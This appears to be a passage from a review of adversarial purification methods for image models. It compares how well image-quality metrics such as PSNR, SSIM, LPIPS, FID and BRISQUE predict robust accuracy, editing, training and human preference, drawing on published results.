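The theorem shows that C never increases as D or P grows, and that C is convex if the distance d is convex in its second argument. The proof follows Blau and Michaeli's, but adds the fact that tossing a coin to choose between two methods gives exactly the average of their error rates.

The two-value example from the previous section illustrates this. Let +1 and −1 be the two classes, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1. A classifier trained only on clean values could put its boundary anywhere between −1 and +1 and never misclassify them. The table shows its error rate after each kind of purification, for two possible boundaries.

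| Purifier | Average squared error | Errors, boundary at 0 | Errors, boundary at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.45 | 15.9% | 19.3% |
| Sign rule | 0.63 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Posterior sample | 0.90 | 22.5% | 22.5% |

With the boundary at 0.5, the posterior mean produces many values just above 0, which the classifier assigns to the wrong class. The posterior mean is the only purifier with a squared error as low as 0.45, so C is 19.3% at that limit. Allowing a squared error of 0.63 is enough to lower C to 15.9%. With the boundary at 0, allowing more distortion doesn't lower C. The theorem permits both cases, so it doesn't determine how much accuracy a purifier loses by aiming for a high PSNR.

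Liu and Zhang's second version of the theorem uses the best possible classifier for the restored images instead of a fixed one. The lowest error rate still never increases as the limits loosen, though they did not prove that it is convex. They also show that restoring the images first can't achieve a lower error rate than the best classifier for the damaged images, because processing can't add information about the class. Purification helps in practice because the classifier is fixed and was never suited to attacked images.

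Liu and colleagues therefore advise researchers who know how the damage arises to simulate it, train a classifier on the damaged images and skip restoration. Their advice for researchers who don't know is to keep a fixed classifier and make its error rate an objective when designing the restoration method, instead of minimising distortion and hoping that accuracy improves.

The theorem assumes that the damage does not depend on the restoration method. This holds when an attacker targets only the classifier. But an attacker who knows the purifier can adapt the perturbation to it, so a purifier that was best against the old perturbations may do badly against the new ones.

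### One step or many?

A diffusion model can denoise an image in one step, which gives roughly the blurry posterior mean, or in many steps, which gives a sharper picture. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) argues that classifiers do better on the blurry version.

They used the denoiser for randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an image thousands of times, denoises and classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. If the winning label has a large enough lead, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain L2 length can change the result. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are labelled correctly and have this guarantee up to a stated length. With one-step denoising, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.1% for perturbations of length 0.5, 14 points above the previous record.

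Carlini and colleagues reason that each extra denoising step adds fresh noise and destroys some information about the original. As evidence, they show example photos that they denoised after adding noise with a standard deviation of 1. The one-step versions were blurry but mostly faithful. The many-step versions looked more like real photographs, but the model had added false details that sometimes changed what the photo showed.

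Their own accuracy figures complicate this argument. They also denoised noisy CIFAR-10 images with EDM, a sampler that takes 18 steps and makes no random draws. The Wide-ResNet classifier was trained only on CIFAR-10, while ViT was also trained on a much larger image collection. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on the denoised images.

| Classifier | Denoising | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 |
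|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM, 18 steps | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| ViT | One step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| ViT | EDM, 18 steps | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The many-step sampler did best in every comparison, so taking many steps does not by itself harm accuracy. The random draw is a more likely cause of the harm. In the two-value example, the posterior sample and the sign rule both return perfectly natural values, but the sample is wrong 22.5% of the time and the sign rule 15.9%. When the noisy image leaves the class uncertain, a random draw sometimes picks the less likely class.

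The size of the gain also depended on the classifier. At the highest noise level, EDM added 18 points for Wide-ResNet and only 3 for ViT, perhaps because ViT's broader training had made it more robust to blur. When Carlini and colleagues briefly retrained Wide-ResNet on denoised images, its certified accuracy at length 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.8%. The retraining did not change the denoiser, so its images and any quality scores computed from them stayed the same.

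Li and colleagues pursued the opposite idea, that purified images should look natural and keep the original's meaning. The table compares their one-step consistency model with other denoisers on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Purifier | Standard accuracy | Certified, length 0.25 | Certified, length 0.5 | Certified, length 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, one step | 87.6% | 73.6% | 55.6% | 29.6% |
| EDM, one step | 87.4% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% |
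| EDM, many steps | 89.6% | 77.0% | 60.4% | 34.0% |
| Consistency model | 90.4% | 77.2% | 59.8% | 33.2% |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned with LPIPS | 90.2% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 35.4% |

Li and colleagues report an average gain of 5 points over one-step DDPM. One-step EDM is the fairer baseline because the consistency model learned from EDM, and the average gain over it is about 3 points, or 16 of the 500 images.

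These results are compatible with those of Carlini and colleagues. Like the sign rule, the consistency model and the EDM sampler always turn a given noisy image into the same output. They avoid the blur of the posterior mean without relying on a random draw. Sharp detail therefore seems to help a classifier when it follows from the evidence in the noisy image, and to hurt when the model adds it without that evidence.

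Naturalness, as FID measures it, explains little of the gain. The next table lists the FID scores from Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment next to the certified accuracies.

| Fine-tuning loss | FID at noise 0.25 | Certified accuracy, length 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 77.2% |
| L1 | 96.8 | 76.4% |
| L2 | 102.1 | 77.0% |
| LPIPS | 20.5 | 79.4% |

Fine-tuning with L2 gave the worst FID but reduced the number of correctly classified images by only one out of 500. Fine-tuning with LPIPS gave the best FID and the best accuracy, but LPIPS compares features from an image classifier, so training on it may help other classifiers directly.

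Li and colleagues' comparison with Diffusion Calibration also tests the advice to optimise the task itself. That method fine-tunes a diffusion model to help one classifier, here Wide-ResNet. With that classifier, it reached a certified accuracy of 59.2% at length 0.5, about the same as the 59.8% from LPIPS fine-tuning. With two other classifiers, it was 5 percentage points below LPIPS fine-tuning. A purifier tuned to one model's errors may therefore be a poor choice if other models will be used on the images.

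### FID against robust accuracy

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification brings attacked images closer to clean ones as measured by FID, but moves each image further from its own original in pixel values. This finding doesn't establish that the purifier with the best FID protects best.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying the number of denoising steps for three samplers. The table gives FID relative to the clean originals, then robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the purifier's random noise. The FID values are small because they were computed from a set of 768 Inception features instead of the usual set, so they can't be compared with ordinary FID scores.

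| Steps | DDPM | Reverse-only | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.245, 0.1% | 0.192, 0.6% | 0.253, 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.198, 1.0% | 0.150, 3.5% | 0.225, 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.154, 8.6% | 0.161, 18.5% | 0.179, 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.140, 23.7% | 0.184, 34.9% | 0.145, 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.139, 35.3% | 0.201, 43.0% | 0.148, 15.6% |

FID and robust accuracy improve together with DDPM, but not with the reverse-only sampler. That sampler's FID is best at 20 steps, where the purifier barely protects the classifier, and worst at 150 steps, where robust accuracy is the highest in the table.

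The 15 settings form 105 pairs, one of which is tied on robust accuracy. In 79 of the other 104, the setting with the better FID was also more robust. But many of the 104 pairs include a setting with 10 or 20 steps, where robust accuracy never exceeds 3.5%. Among the nine settings with 50 steps or more, the setting with the better FID was more robust in 18 of 36 pairs, the number expected by chance.

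The distance between CLIP embeddings, which is meant to measure change in meaning, predicted robust accuracy no better. Yuezhang and Wei measured the cosine distance between each image's embedding and that of its clean original. Ten steps of DDPM made this distance 0.029 smaller than it was for the attacked images, but robust accuracy was only 0.1%. After 150 steps, the distance was 0.033 larger than for the attacked images, and robust accuracy was 35.3%. More denoising removes more of the perturbation but also changes more of the content, and at least here, the CLIP distance reflected the change in content more strongly.

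### How far a purifier shrinks a perturbation

Yuezhang and Wei propose a different predictor, the compression rate. Purify an image x and a copy with a small random perturbation η, using the same random noise inside the purifier f both times. The compression rate is the distance between the two outputs divided by the distance between the two inputs:

compression rate = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

For DDPM with 100 steps, the average compression rate is 0.231. A lower rate means that less of the perturbation reaches the classifier. In 102 of the same 104 pairs, the setting with the lower compression rate was more robust.

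The rate can also be used to predict accuracy. Each purified clean image has a smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, and the predicted accuracy is the share of images for which this perturbation is larger than the shrunken attack.

| Sampler, 100 steps | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse-only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
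| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

DDIM scores best on PSNR and SSIM, which compare each output with the original image. The compression rate instead compares two outputs, the purified clean image and the purified attacked image. If a purifier changes the clean and attacked versions in the same way, PSNR falls but the compression rate does not rise.

Large changes can be harmless because a classifier is sensitive to very few directions. In Yuezhang and Wei's model, an attack succeeds only if the part of the change that points in a harmful direction exceeds a threshold. DDPM moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 3.6. If that change pointed in a random direction among the 3,072 pixel values, its component along any one harmful direction would be only about 3.6 / √3072, or 0.065. The attack's perturbation has a length of only 1.08, but the attacker chooses it to point in a harmful direction.

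To check this model, they blended a harmful direction with random ones while keeping the length constant. Accuracy stayed high for most of the range, then typically fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of it. A threshold would produce this sharp drop.

A purifier needs high standard accuracy as well as a good compression rate, because one that returned the same grey square for every image would have a perfect rate of 0 but destroy all the content. Yuezhang and Wei measured the link on CIFAR-10 with one classifier and closely related diffusion samplers. They made predictions for ImageNet, such as 42% robust accuracy for DDPM, but lacked the computing power to run the full attack there.

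### Colours outside the training set

Researchers usually measure standard accuracy on test images that resemble the purifier's training images. Chen and Lu argue that this hides a weakness of diffusion purifiers. They made a dataset called ColoredImageNet by giving each ImageNet photo the colours of 20 other photos in turn. DiffPure and two other diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy on these images as MAEP did.

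They attribute this to classifiers and diffusion models learning from different versions of the same photos. Developers often train classifiers on recoloured and rotated copies, so that the classifier still recognises a cat in an odd colour. They avoid such copies when training diffusion models, which would otherwise learn to generate unnatural pictures. The purifier may therefore alter an unusual image that the classifier would have read correctly.

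Training the diffusion model on the wrong dataset can also raise standard accuracy while weakening the defence. When Chen and Lu purified CIFAR-10 images with a model trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, DiffPure's standard accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.5%, but its robust accuracy fell from 89.5% to 69.0%.

### OSCP, DBLP and DiffCAP

OSCP beat DiffPure on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, though only narrowly on PSNR. It also had higher robust accuracy on ImageNet against an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, with a budget of 8/255.

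| Classifier | DiffPure | OSCP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 5.2 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 52.2% | 57.9% | 5.7 |
| Swin-B | 45.1% | 53.9% | 8.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 42.9% | 49.1% | 6.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.6% | 34.1% | 17.5 |

The metrics ranked the right method first here, but they couldn't have predicted the accuracies. DiffPure's robust accuracy ranges from 16.6% to 53.8% depending on the classifier, while its fidelity scores would hardly vary because they mostly reflect the purifier's own changes to the image.

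The two comparisons also used different settings. For the quality scores, both purifiers added noise up to step 250 out of 1,000. For the accuracy test, OSCP stayed at 250 but DiffPure stopped at 100. With less noise, DiffPure's images were probably closer to their originals than in the quality test, and perhaps closer than OSCP's. If they were closer than OSCP's, then OSCP had better robust accuracy despite its worse fidelity.

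Raising OSCP's noise level from step 20 to step 250 increased robust accuracy against a simpler attack on ResNet-50 from 43.4% to 68.4%, but reduced standard accuracy from 81.2% to 76.6%. More noise normally lowers fidelity, so the setting with the best PSNR would probably have been the weakest defence.

In the OSCP paper's face recognition test, "correct" has a narrow meaning. The attacker wants the system to mistake each face for a particular person, and the defence succeeds if the system doesn't make that match. OSCP succeeded for 86.8% of faces with the ArcFace system. But a purifier that made every face unrecognisable would also succeed, so this figure doesn't show that the system could still identify the right person.

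Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, present a similar fast purifier, which uses edges at several scales to preserve detail. They claim better image quality as well as better robustness than earlier methods. Their CIFAR-10 results compare it with DiffPure and ADBM, another diffusion purifier, under three kinds of budget. (An L1 budget caps the sum of all the changes to pixel values.)

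| Purifier | Standard accuracy | Robust, L-infinity | Robust, L1 | Robust, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| DBLP | 94.8% | 58.4% | 64.4% | 59.4% |

DBLP leads by more than 10 points under two of the budgets and comes last under L2, so a single image-quality ranking of these purifiers can't match both orders.

DiffCAP, the purifier by Fu and colleagues, chooses its noise level by how stable an image's embedding is, not by image quality. Like the compression rate, this stability depends on how an output responds to a small change in the input. An image with a stable embedding may still lose small details such as lettering, which DiffPure smeared in Fu and colleagues' tests, so even one purifier can need a different quality threshold for each task.

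### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Testing the classifier directly is better than relying on image quality, but a weak attack can make a poor defence look strong. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has fallen as researchers have given the attacker more information.

| What the attacker used | Source | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier alone | Chen and Lu | 87.3% |
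| Approximate gradients through the purifier | Nie and colleagues | 70.64% |
| Full gradients, averaged over random draws | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| Full gradients and the purifier's exact random noise | Yuezhang and Wei | 23.7% |

Lee and Kim's attack was better than the one in DiffPure's original evaluation at finding perturbations that survive purification, so the 24-point decline between the two tests does not mean that DiffPure's images became that much worse. The attack does not explain the whole decline, because the tests also used different image samples and diffusion models.

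The last row is more debatable. DiffPure draws fresh noise each time, and a perturbation designed for one draw works poorly on another. Yuezhang and Wei found that the best perturbations for two different draws were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of only 0.08. When the attacker averaged the gradients over 15 draws, the similarity between the resulting perturbation and the best one for a given draw rose to 0.17, and robust accuracy in their tests was 59.3%. It was 23.7% when the attacker knew the draw.

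A real attacker usually can't know the noise draw in advance, so 23.7% is too low for a system that keeps its noise secret. The 59.3% may be too high, because an attacker who averages over many more draws could find a stronger perturbation. The fixed-noise test is more informative for comparing how well purifiers remove perturbations, because it takes away the benefit of merely confusing the attacker.

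Weak attacks can also make fidelity look like a better predictor than it is. A perturbation designed for the classifier alone may stop working after slight smoothing, so a purifier that changes very little can win on both PSNR and robust accuracy. MAEP did this, but Chen and Lu's attacks did not take the purifier into account. They defend this setting as practical, and it may be when attackers don't know a purifier is in use.

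Results for ScoreOpt, another diffusion purifier, suggest how much the choice of attack can matter. Its two versions scored 82% and 89% on CIFAR-10 in Chen and Lu's tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. In the DBLP results, ScoreOpt scored 13.3% under an L-infinity attack, with a different classifier. MAEP purifies images without randomness, so an attacker could compute gradients through it directly. Its robust accuracy under such an attack could be far below 73.94%.

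## Do the metrics predict success in editing, training and human viewing?

LPIPS and SSIM roughly predict how well a purified image will work for editing, but none of the five metrics is reliable enough to replace testing the edits. In the main studies on training, researchers did not score the purified images they trained on, and in one of these studies the images became more useful after the researchers added noise. When people judged purified images in another study, one of their favourite purifiers ranked only ninth out of 16 on PSNR.

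### Identity after editing

Sun and colleagues scored their purified portraits, then edited them with tools including StarGAN, which changes features such as hair colour, and InstructPix2Pix, which follows written instructions. They compared each edit with the same edit of the clean original. One measure was identity similarity, the cosine similarity between a face-recognition network's numerical summaries of the two faces.

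To test whether a metric could have predicted this result, we can rank the purifiers by the metric before editing and by identity similarity after editing. The table shows both ranks, with 1 as the best, for portraits protected with Anti-Forgery.

| Purifier | Identity similarity after editing | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-RSR | 1 (0.866) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
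| GridPure | 2 (0.845) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| FreqPure | 3 (0.750) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| DiffPure | 4 (0.740) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation ρ measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a purifier's two ranks and n is the number of purifiers,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For PSNR, the differences are 0, 2, −1 and −1, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The next table gives the correlations for all four protections against editing. Its last column gives the average for the four protections against talking-face videos.

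| Metric | Anti-Forgery | DF-RAP | FaceShield | FaceLock | Average, editing | Average, talking faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| SSIM | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| FID | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| BRISQUE | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Four purifiers are too few to separate the metrics, because a metric unrelated to identity would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more by chance one time in six. The results for different protections also aren't independent, since they share the same faces.

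Tiny differences can also change the correlations a lot. Under FaceShield, identity similarity was 0.6264 for FreqPure and 0.6257 for TIP-RSR. If their order had been reversed, SSIM's correlation would have been −0.4 instead of −0.8, and its average for editing would have been 0.6. So the averages for editing are not evidence that SSIM, LPIPS or FID predicts edits better than PSNR.

### The FaceShield exception

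On portraits protected with FaceShield, DiffPure had the lowest SSIM before editing (0.739) but the highest identity similarity afterwards (0.699). TIP-RSR had by far the highest SSIM before editing (0.910), but its identity similarity afterwards was only 0.626. TIP-RSR's edits were still closer to the clean edits by SSIM, LPIPS and FID, so an edit can score well on the whole picture even when the face has changed.

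TIP-RSR may have left part of FaceShield's perturbation in the face. When Sun and colleagues tried its JPEG compression and shrinking alone, the PSNR of the edits rose only from 21.8 to 22.2 dB against FaceShield, compared with a rise from 12.9 to 27.4 dB against DF-RAP. TIP-RSR also blends the protected image into the face, which may have added to the remaining perturbation. DiffPure redraws fine detail everywhere, which lowers SSIM but may remove more of the perturbation. Leftover perturbation can't be the whole explanation, because compression and shrinking also did little against FaceLock, where TIP-RSR preserved identity best.

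With DF-RAP, most of the metrics correctly predicted that GridPure would preserve identity poorly. GridPure ranked last on PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID, and its identity similarity was 0.417, less than half of TIP-RSR's. But this is only weak evidence for PSNR, because it ranked GridPure last under every protection, including those where GridPure preserved identity well.

### Talking faces

Sun and colleagues also gave purified portraits to Hallo, a program that turns a portrait and a voice recording into a video of the person speaking. FreqPure's portraits had the second-best PSNR under all four protections, but the videos made from them had the worst identity similarity and the least accurate lip movements every time.

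TIP-RSR scored well on almost everything, which makes most of the metrics look more predictive than they are. Excluding it leaves 24 comparisons between pairs of diffusion purifiers across the eight protections. The table shows how many times each metric favoured the purifier that later preserved identity better, compared with about 12 expected from guessing.

| Metric | Correct choices out of 24 |
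|---|---|
| LPIPS | 18 |
| SSIM | 16 |
| FID | 16 |
| BRISQUE | 13 |
| PSNR | 6 |

GridPure had a low PSNR but preserved identity best of the three under six of the eight protections, so PSNR was a worse predictor than guessing. If a slight drift in colour or brightness caused the low PSNR, that drift probably had little effect on the face-recognition network.

### A larger editing test

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao and colleagues tested purifiers on 2,100 tasks in which Stable Diffusion repaints part of a picture to match a text description. They protected the pictures with six tools, each with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their own purifier, EditorClean, adds light Gaussian noise and then has a large image-editing model redraw the same scene without the noise. They compared it with GridPure, JPEG compression and IMPRESS, which adjusts an image until an autoencoder can reproduce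 it consistently.

The table lists scores for purified images separately from scores for edits. The reference for a purified image is its clean original, and the reference for an edit is the same edit applied to the clean original.

| Protection and purifier | LPIPS, purified ↓ | FID, purified ↓ | PSNR, edited ↑ | LPIPS, edited ↓ | FID, edited ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist, GridPure | 0.250 | 102.2 | 16.08 | 0.442 | 38.4 |
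| Mist, EditorClean | 0.297 | 108.5 | 17.87 | 0.343 | 29.9 |
| PhotoGuard, GridPure | 0.254 | 103.0 | 16.11 | 0.438 | 38.7 |
| PhotoGuard, EditorClean | 0.297 | 115.9 | 17.52 | 0.365 | 33.9 |
| DiffusionGuard, GridPure | 0.117 | 63.6 | 16.58 | 0.418 | 37.4 |
| DiffusionGuard, JPEG | 0.232 | 52.7 | 18.35 | 0.339 | 28.7 |

On images protected with Mist and PhotoGuard, GridPure's purified images scored better than EditorClean's, but edits made from them scored worse. On images protected with DiffusionGuard, JPEG compression left twice the LPIPS that GridPure did, yet edits of the JPEG-compressed images were better on all three measures.

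LPIPS still predicted the overall order fairly well. Across protections, the rankings of the four purifiers and the unpurified images by LPIPS before editing and by PSNR after editing had an average correlation of 0.80. With FID in place of LPIPS, the average was 0.67. Much of this agreement comes from the top and bottom of the rankings, because EditorClean was first or second before editing and first afterwards, while IMPRESS was usually last both times.

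Zhao and colleagues conclude that removing the perturbation matters more than restoring the pixels, and they suggest that GridPure sometimes leaves traces of the perturbation. But their control test, which compared edits of unprotected pictures with and without purification, suggests another cause.

| Purifier | PSNR of edits, unprotected pictures | PSNR of edits, protected pictures |
|---|---|---|
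| JPEG | 22.2 | 16.3 to 18.4 |
| EditorClean | 19.6 | 17.5 to 19.4 |
| GridPure | 16.6 | 16.1 to 16.6 |

Edits of images purified with GridPure were almost as far from the reference when the original image was unperturbed as when it was perturbed, so GridPure's own changes probably caused most of the loss. JPEG compression showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that leftover perturbation did most of the harm. LPIPS on the purified images did not predict how much GridPure's changes would affect editing.

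A low PSNR between two edits doesn't prove that either is bad, because Stable Diffusion can fill a gap in many acceptable ways. On ImageReward, the model that predicts human preferences, edits of unprotected pictures averaged 0.107 when the pictures were untouched, 0.104 after JPEG compression and −0.167 after GridPure. The edits made after GridPure were therefore probably less appealing as well as different. Edits made after JPEG compression also scored higher on ImageReward than those made after GridPure under all six protections, although GridPure's purified images had the better LPIPS every time.

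Scores for the edits can mislead too. Zhao and colleagues used a CLIP score to measure how well edits made with another editor, Step1X-Edit, matched their instructions. The perturbation severely distorted the edits of unpurified PhotoGuard images, yet these scored 21.28, higher than the 20.35 for edits of clean images.

### Training an image generator

Zhao and colleagues also trained DreamBooth on purified photos of 19 subjects and measured how often a classifier put the generated pictures in the right category. For photos protected with either Mist or PhotoGuard, the rate was 61.3% after purification with EditorClean and about 54.5% with GridPure. The original unprotected photos gave 59.2%. GridPure again did worse than EditorClean, despite having better LPIPS and FID scores under these two protections. Those scores came from a different set of pictures, so this is only indirect evidence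 against the metrics.

*Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced UDAP, a purifier that uses a diffusion model's reconstruction error. The model converts an image into noise along a fixed path and then back. A clean photo returns almost unchanged, but a protected one usually comes back visibly changed. UDAP repeatedly adjusts the image's compressed representation until the error is as small as it usually is for clean photos.

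One study trained DreamBooth on purified portraits, with four photos of each person. It generated 80 new portraits with each trained model and scored only the new portraits. Under five protections, BRISQUE ranked UDAP first, followed by GridPure, DiffPure and no purification. The identity score gave the same order except for one tie.

This agreement doesn't contradict BRISQUE's weak results with Sun and colleagues' portraits, because Zheng and colleagues scored pictures that the generator made after training, when the damage from a surviving perturbation was already visible. Someone choosing a purifier before training would have only the purified photos, which they did not score.

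BRISQUE was also a poor measure of how large a failure was. In another test, Zheng and colleagues protected half of each person's photos and varied when UDAP stopped.

| UDAP stops | Identity score ↑ | BRISQUE ↓ | FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 rounds | 0.68 | 18.1 | 144.3 |
| After 50 rounds | 0.22 | 21.1 | 164.5 |
| When the error is below 0.004 | 0.63 | 19.8 | 145.7 |
| When the error is below 0.005 | 0.28 | 24.5 | 232.9 |

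Stopping after 50 rounds instead of 100 worsened BRISQUE by only 3 points, but the generator mostly lost the person's identity. In the main test, UDAP and GridPure differed by 5 points in BRISQUE but by only 0.04 in identity score.

### Training a classifier

Unlearnable examples are training images with perturbations that a classifier learns to recognise instead of the objects, so it fails on clean photos. In *ECLIPSE*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how useful purified training images were by training a classifier on them and testing it on clean photos. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images scored 94.95%, while one trained on images with a perturbation called SEP scored 9.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

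ECLIPSE purifies the images with a diffusion model, converts 40% of them to greyscale and adds Gaussian noise to all of them. The table shows the effect of leaving out either the greyscale conversion or the noise. EM, another kind of perturbation, mainly affects colour and other broad patterns.

| Steps | Accuracy, SEP | Accuracy, EM | Average, eight perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion and greyscale | 41.3% | 73.2% | 74.7% |
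| Diffusion and noise | 84.1% | 61.3% | 78.8% |
| All three | 82.9% | 82.8% | 83.8% |

Wang and colleagues report no image-quality scores, but we can estimate how the noise affects PSNR. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, adds about 0.05² = 0.0025 to the mean squared error. That would lower a purified image's PSNR from 23.6 dB, the DDPM average in Yuezhang and Wei's CIFAR-10 tests, to about 21.6 dB. The same noise doubled accuracy under SEP, so here the less faithful images were much better for training.

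Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing purified SEP images with their clean originals. The leftover perturbation closely resembled features of the clean images, so a classifier could still learn it as a shortcut. The extra noise disrupted this perturbation. Turning images grey helps against EM by removing the colours that carry much of its signal. SSIM probably wouldn't measure most of this colour change.

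The best amount of diffusion noise also depended on the perturbation. Raising it from 50 to 100 steps increased accuracy under SEP from 55.1% to 82.9%, but reduced accuracy under four of the other seven perturbations. Less noise should keep the images closer to their originals, so choosing the setting by fidelity would have worked for some perturbations but led to much lower accuracy under SEP.

Purification also lowers accuracy when the training images are clean to begin with. ResNet-18 scored 90.4% after training on clean images purified with ECLIPSE, and 85.2% after training on clean images compressed with JPEG. Fidelity scores might help predict this loss, but they can't show whether a shortcut remains.

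### What people prefer

Most human studies in this area, including those by Hönig and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues, concern other kinds of images, but Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024) studied purified images in *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*. They attacked photos with ten methods designed to raise their score on Linearity, a neural network that rates image quality. They then purified the photos in 16 ways and asked people to compare the visual quality of the results. People preferred three kinds of purifier: Real-ESRGAN, an upscaling network; MPRNet, which removes noise and blur; and methods based on DiffPure.

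The main paper leaves the survey's design to a supplement and does not report whether people's choices correlated with the automatic scores. Readers can still compare the purifiers people preferred with other purifiers on PSNR and SSIM, which the researchers averaged over clean and attacked photos.

| Purifier | Among people's favourites? | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | Yes | 32.48 | 0.900 |
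| DiffPure, then sharpening | Yes | 31.56 | 0.870 |
| DiffPure | Yes | 31.22 | 0.866 |
| Real-ESRGAN | Yes | 29.88 | 0.899 |
| Blurring, then sharpening | No | 32.20 | 0.896 |
| JPEG | No | 31.38 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian blur | No | 29.04 | 0.887 |

PSNR and SSIM both ranked MPRNet first. Real-ESRGAN came second on SSIM but ninth on PSNR, and DiffPure came eighth on SSIM, behind plain Gaussian blur. Each metric therefore ranked at least one of the viewers' favourites low. Real-ESRGAN's popularity is also surprising because the researchers noticed disturbing artefacts in its textured areas. People may have valued its sharpness elsewhere in the picture.

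A purifier can produce images that people like but that work poorly for the model that uses them. Linearity's ratings of images purified with Real-ESRGAN differed from its ratings of the clean photos by 36% on average, compared with 9% for DiffPure. Some of that difference could reflect an actual gain in sharpness. But Real-ESRGAN also preserved the order of Linearity's ratings less well, with a rank correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.75 for DiffPure.

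In the later *Guardians of Image Quality* benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues, the human ratings are for the photos before attack or purification. On the benchmark's combined SSIM and PSNR score, shrinking a photo and enlarging it back scored highest among the purifiers, at 1.77, and Gaussian blur tied with MPRNet at 1.74. Resizing and blurring both scored higher than DiffPure, at 1.52, even though people in the earlier study had preferred DiffPure-based methods to blurring. The two studies used different photos and attacks, so the comparison is indirect, but it gives reason to doubt that the combined score reflects what people like.
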